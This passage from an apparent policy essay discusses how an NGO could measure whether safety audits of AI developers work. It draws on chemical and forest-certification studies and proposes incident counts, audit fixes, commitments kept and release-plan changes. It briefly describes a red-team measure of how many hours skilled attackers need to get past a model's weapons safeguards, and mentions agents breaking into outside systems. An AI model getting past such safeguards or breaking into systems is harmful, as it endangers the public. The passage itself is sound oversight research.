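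Even these figures are optimistic. The companies use similar methods, so a flaw in one model may well exist in the others, in which case nine companies provide fewer than nine independent trials. The risk also changes as models become more capable, so thirty-three years without an incident would mostly be evidence about models that nobody uses any more. Showing that audits reduced the risk would take even longer, because it requires a reliable estimate of the risk without them.

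King and Lenox faced a milder version of this problem. They noted that chemical accidents were too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance, so they measured its everyday toxic emissions instead.

### Measures that come sooner

An NGO can do something similar by tracking events that are common enough to count, though each kind can mislead.

Incidents are the closest equivalent to emissions. Examples include an agent breaking into an outside system or a thief copying part of a model. Suppose the nine developers together have 18 moderately serious incidents a year, and audits halve that number. Records would then show 36 incidents in the two years before the audits and 18 in the two years after, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

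The public sees only reported incidents. Suppose ten incidents happen and a developer reports five. If an audit then reduces the number of incidents to eight but persuades the developer to report seven, the public count rises although the company has become safer. The chemical industry's own figures show a similar difficulty. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024), members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen 2% since 2017, while the number of plants reporting them had risen 14%. Emissions per reporting plant therefore fell by about a tenth, but readers can't tell whether plants became cleaner or the new reporters were just small.

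A legal duty to report incidents, with fixed definitions, would help. The federal register that King and Lenox used relied on a similar duty, which applied to both members and non-members. The NGO should also weight incidents by severity, as King and Lenox did with arsenic, so that a developer can't improve its score by preventing many trivial faults while ignoring a grave one.

The share of audit findings that a company fixes is easier to collect, because the auditor already has the list, but many findings are trivial. Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage (2014), in *Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?*, examined 1,162 corrective action requests that FSC auditors issued to 35 Mexican forests. Most dealt with minor procedural matters, and they more often concerned social, economic or legal issues than the environment. But a study of 129 certified forests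 in 21 countries, which Blackman and colleagues cite in their later work, found that most requests required substantial changes in practice. The value of this measure therefore depends on the auditor.

A developer that fixes 45 of 50 findings scores 90%, even if one of the five left unfixed would let an intruder steal its best model. The Accord had the same problem, because factories removed lockable gates quickly but left fire alarms until later. The auditor can grade each finding before the developer sees the list, publish a separate figure for serious findings, and count a repair only after a retest.

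An NGO can also count the commitments a developer keeps, at least when the commitment is to publish something. But a company could raise its score by dropping promises it has broken. If it has kept 14 of 20 promises, it scores 70%, but if it then drops five of the six it broke, it scores 14 out of 15, or 93%. The NGO should therefore count a dropped promise as broken, though the measure will still favour companies that promise little.

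The most direct evidence that an audit mattered is a change in a release decision, such as delaying a model, adding a safeguard or limiting who can use it because of what the auditors found. But a company can describe a delay it had already planned as a response to the audit. This measure also misses the benefit of an audit when developers fix problems early because they know it is coming.

The NGO can deal with the false delays by asking the developer to deposit its release plan, including the date and safeguards, with the auditor before the audit starts. Afterwards it can publish how often the final decision differed from the plan. A developer could still deposit a reckless plan to improve on it later, but comparing the plan with the company's previous releases would make this harder.

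Developers supply at least part of the information for all four measures. Satellites gave forest researchers a measure that didn't depend on logging companies' cooperation. The nearest equivalent for AI is a fixed test that outsiders run on every released model. An NGO could record, for instance, how many hours a skilled team needs to get past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons. Such a test would miss models used only inside the company, but it would cover audited and unaudited developers in the same way.

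Attackers also improve with practice, so the hours needed to break a model would fall even if the safeguards stayed the same. The NGO can correct for this by attacking the same unchanged model every time as a comparison, like the uncertified forests. If that model takes 40 hours to break one year and 20 the next, the team has become about twice as fast. A new model that takes 30 hours in the second year would be about as well protected as one that took 60 hours in the first.

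All these comparisons require data from before the audits begin. Miteva and colleagues criticized FSC for not requiring the detailed data collection needed to judge its effects, and urged schemes to include it from the start. Compulsory audits in Illinois start in 2028, so data collection there would need to begin in 2027.
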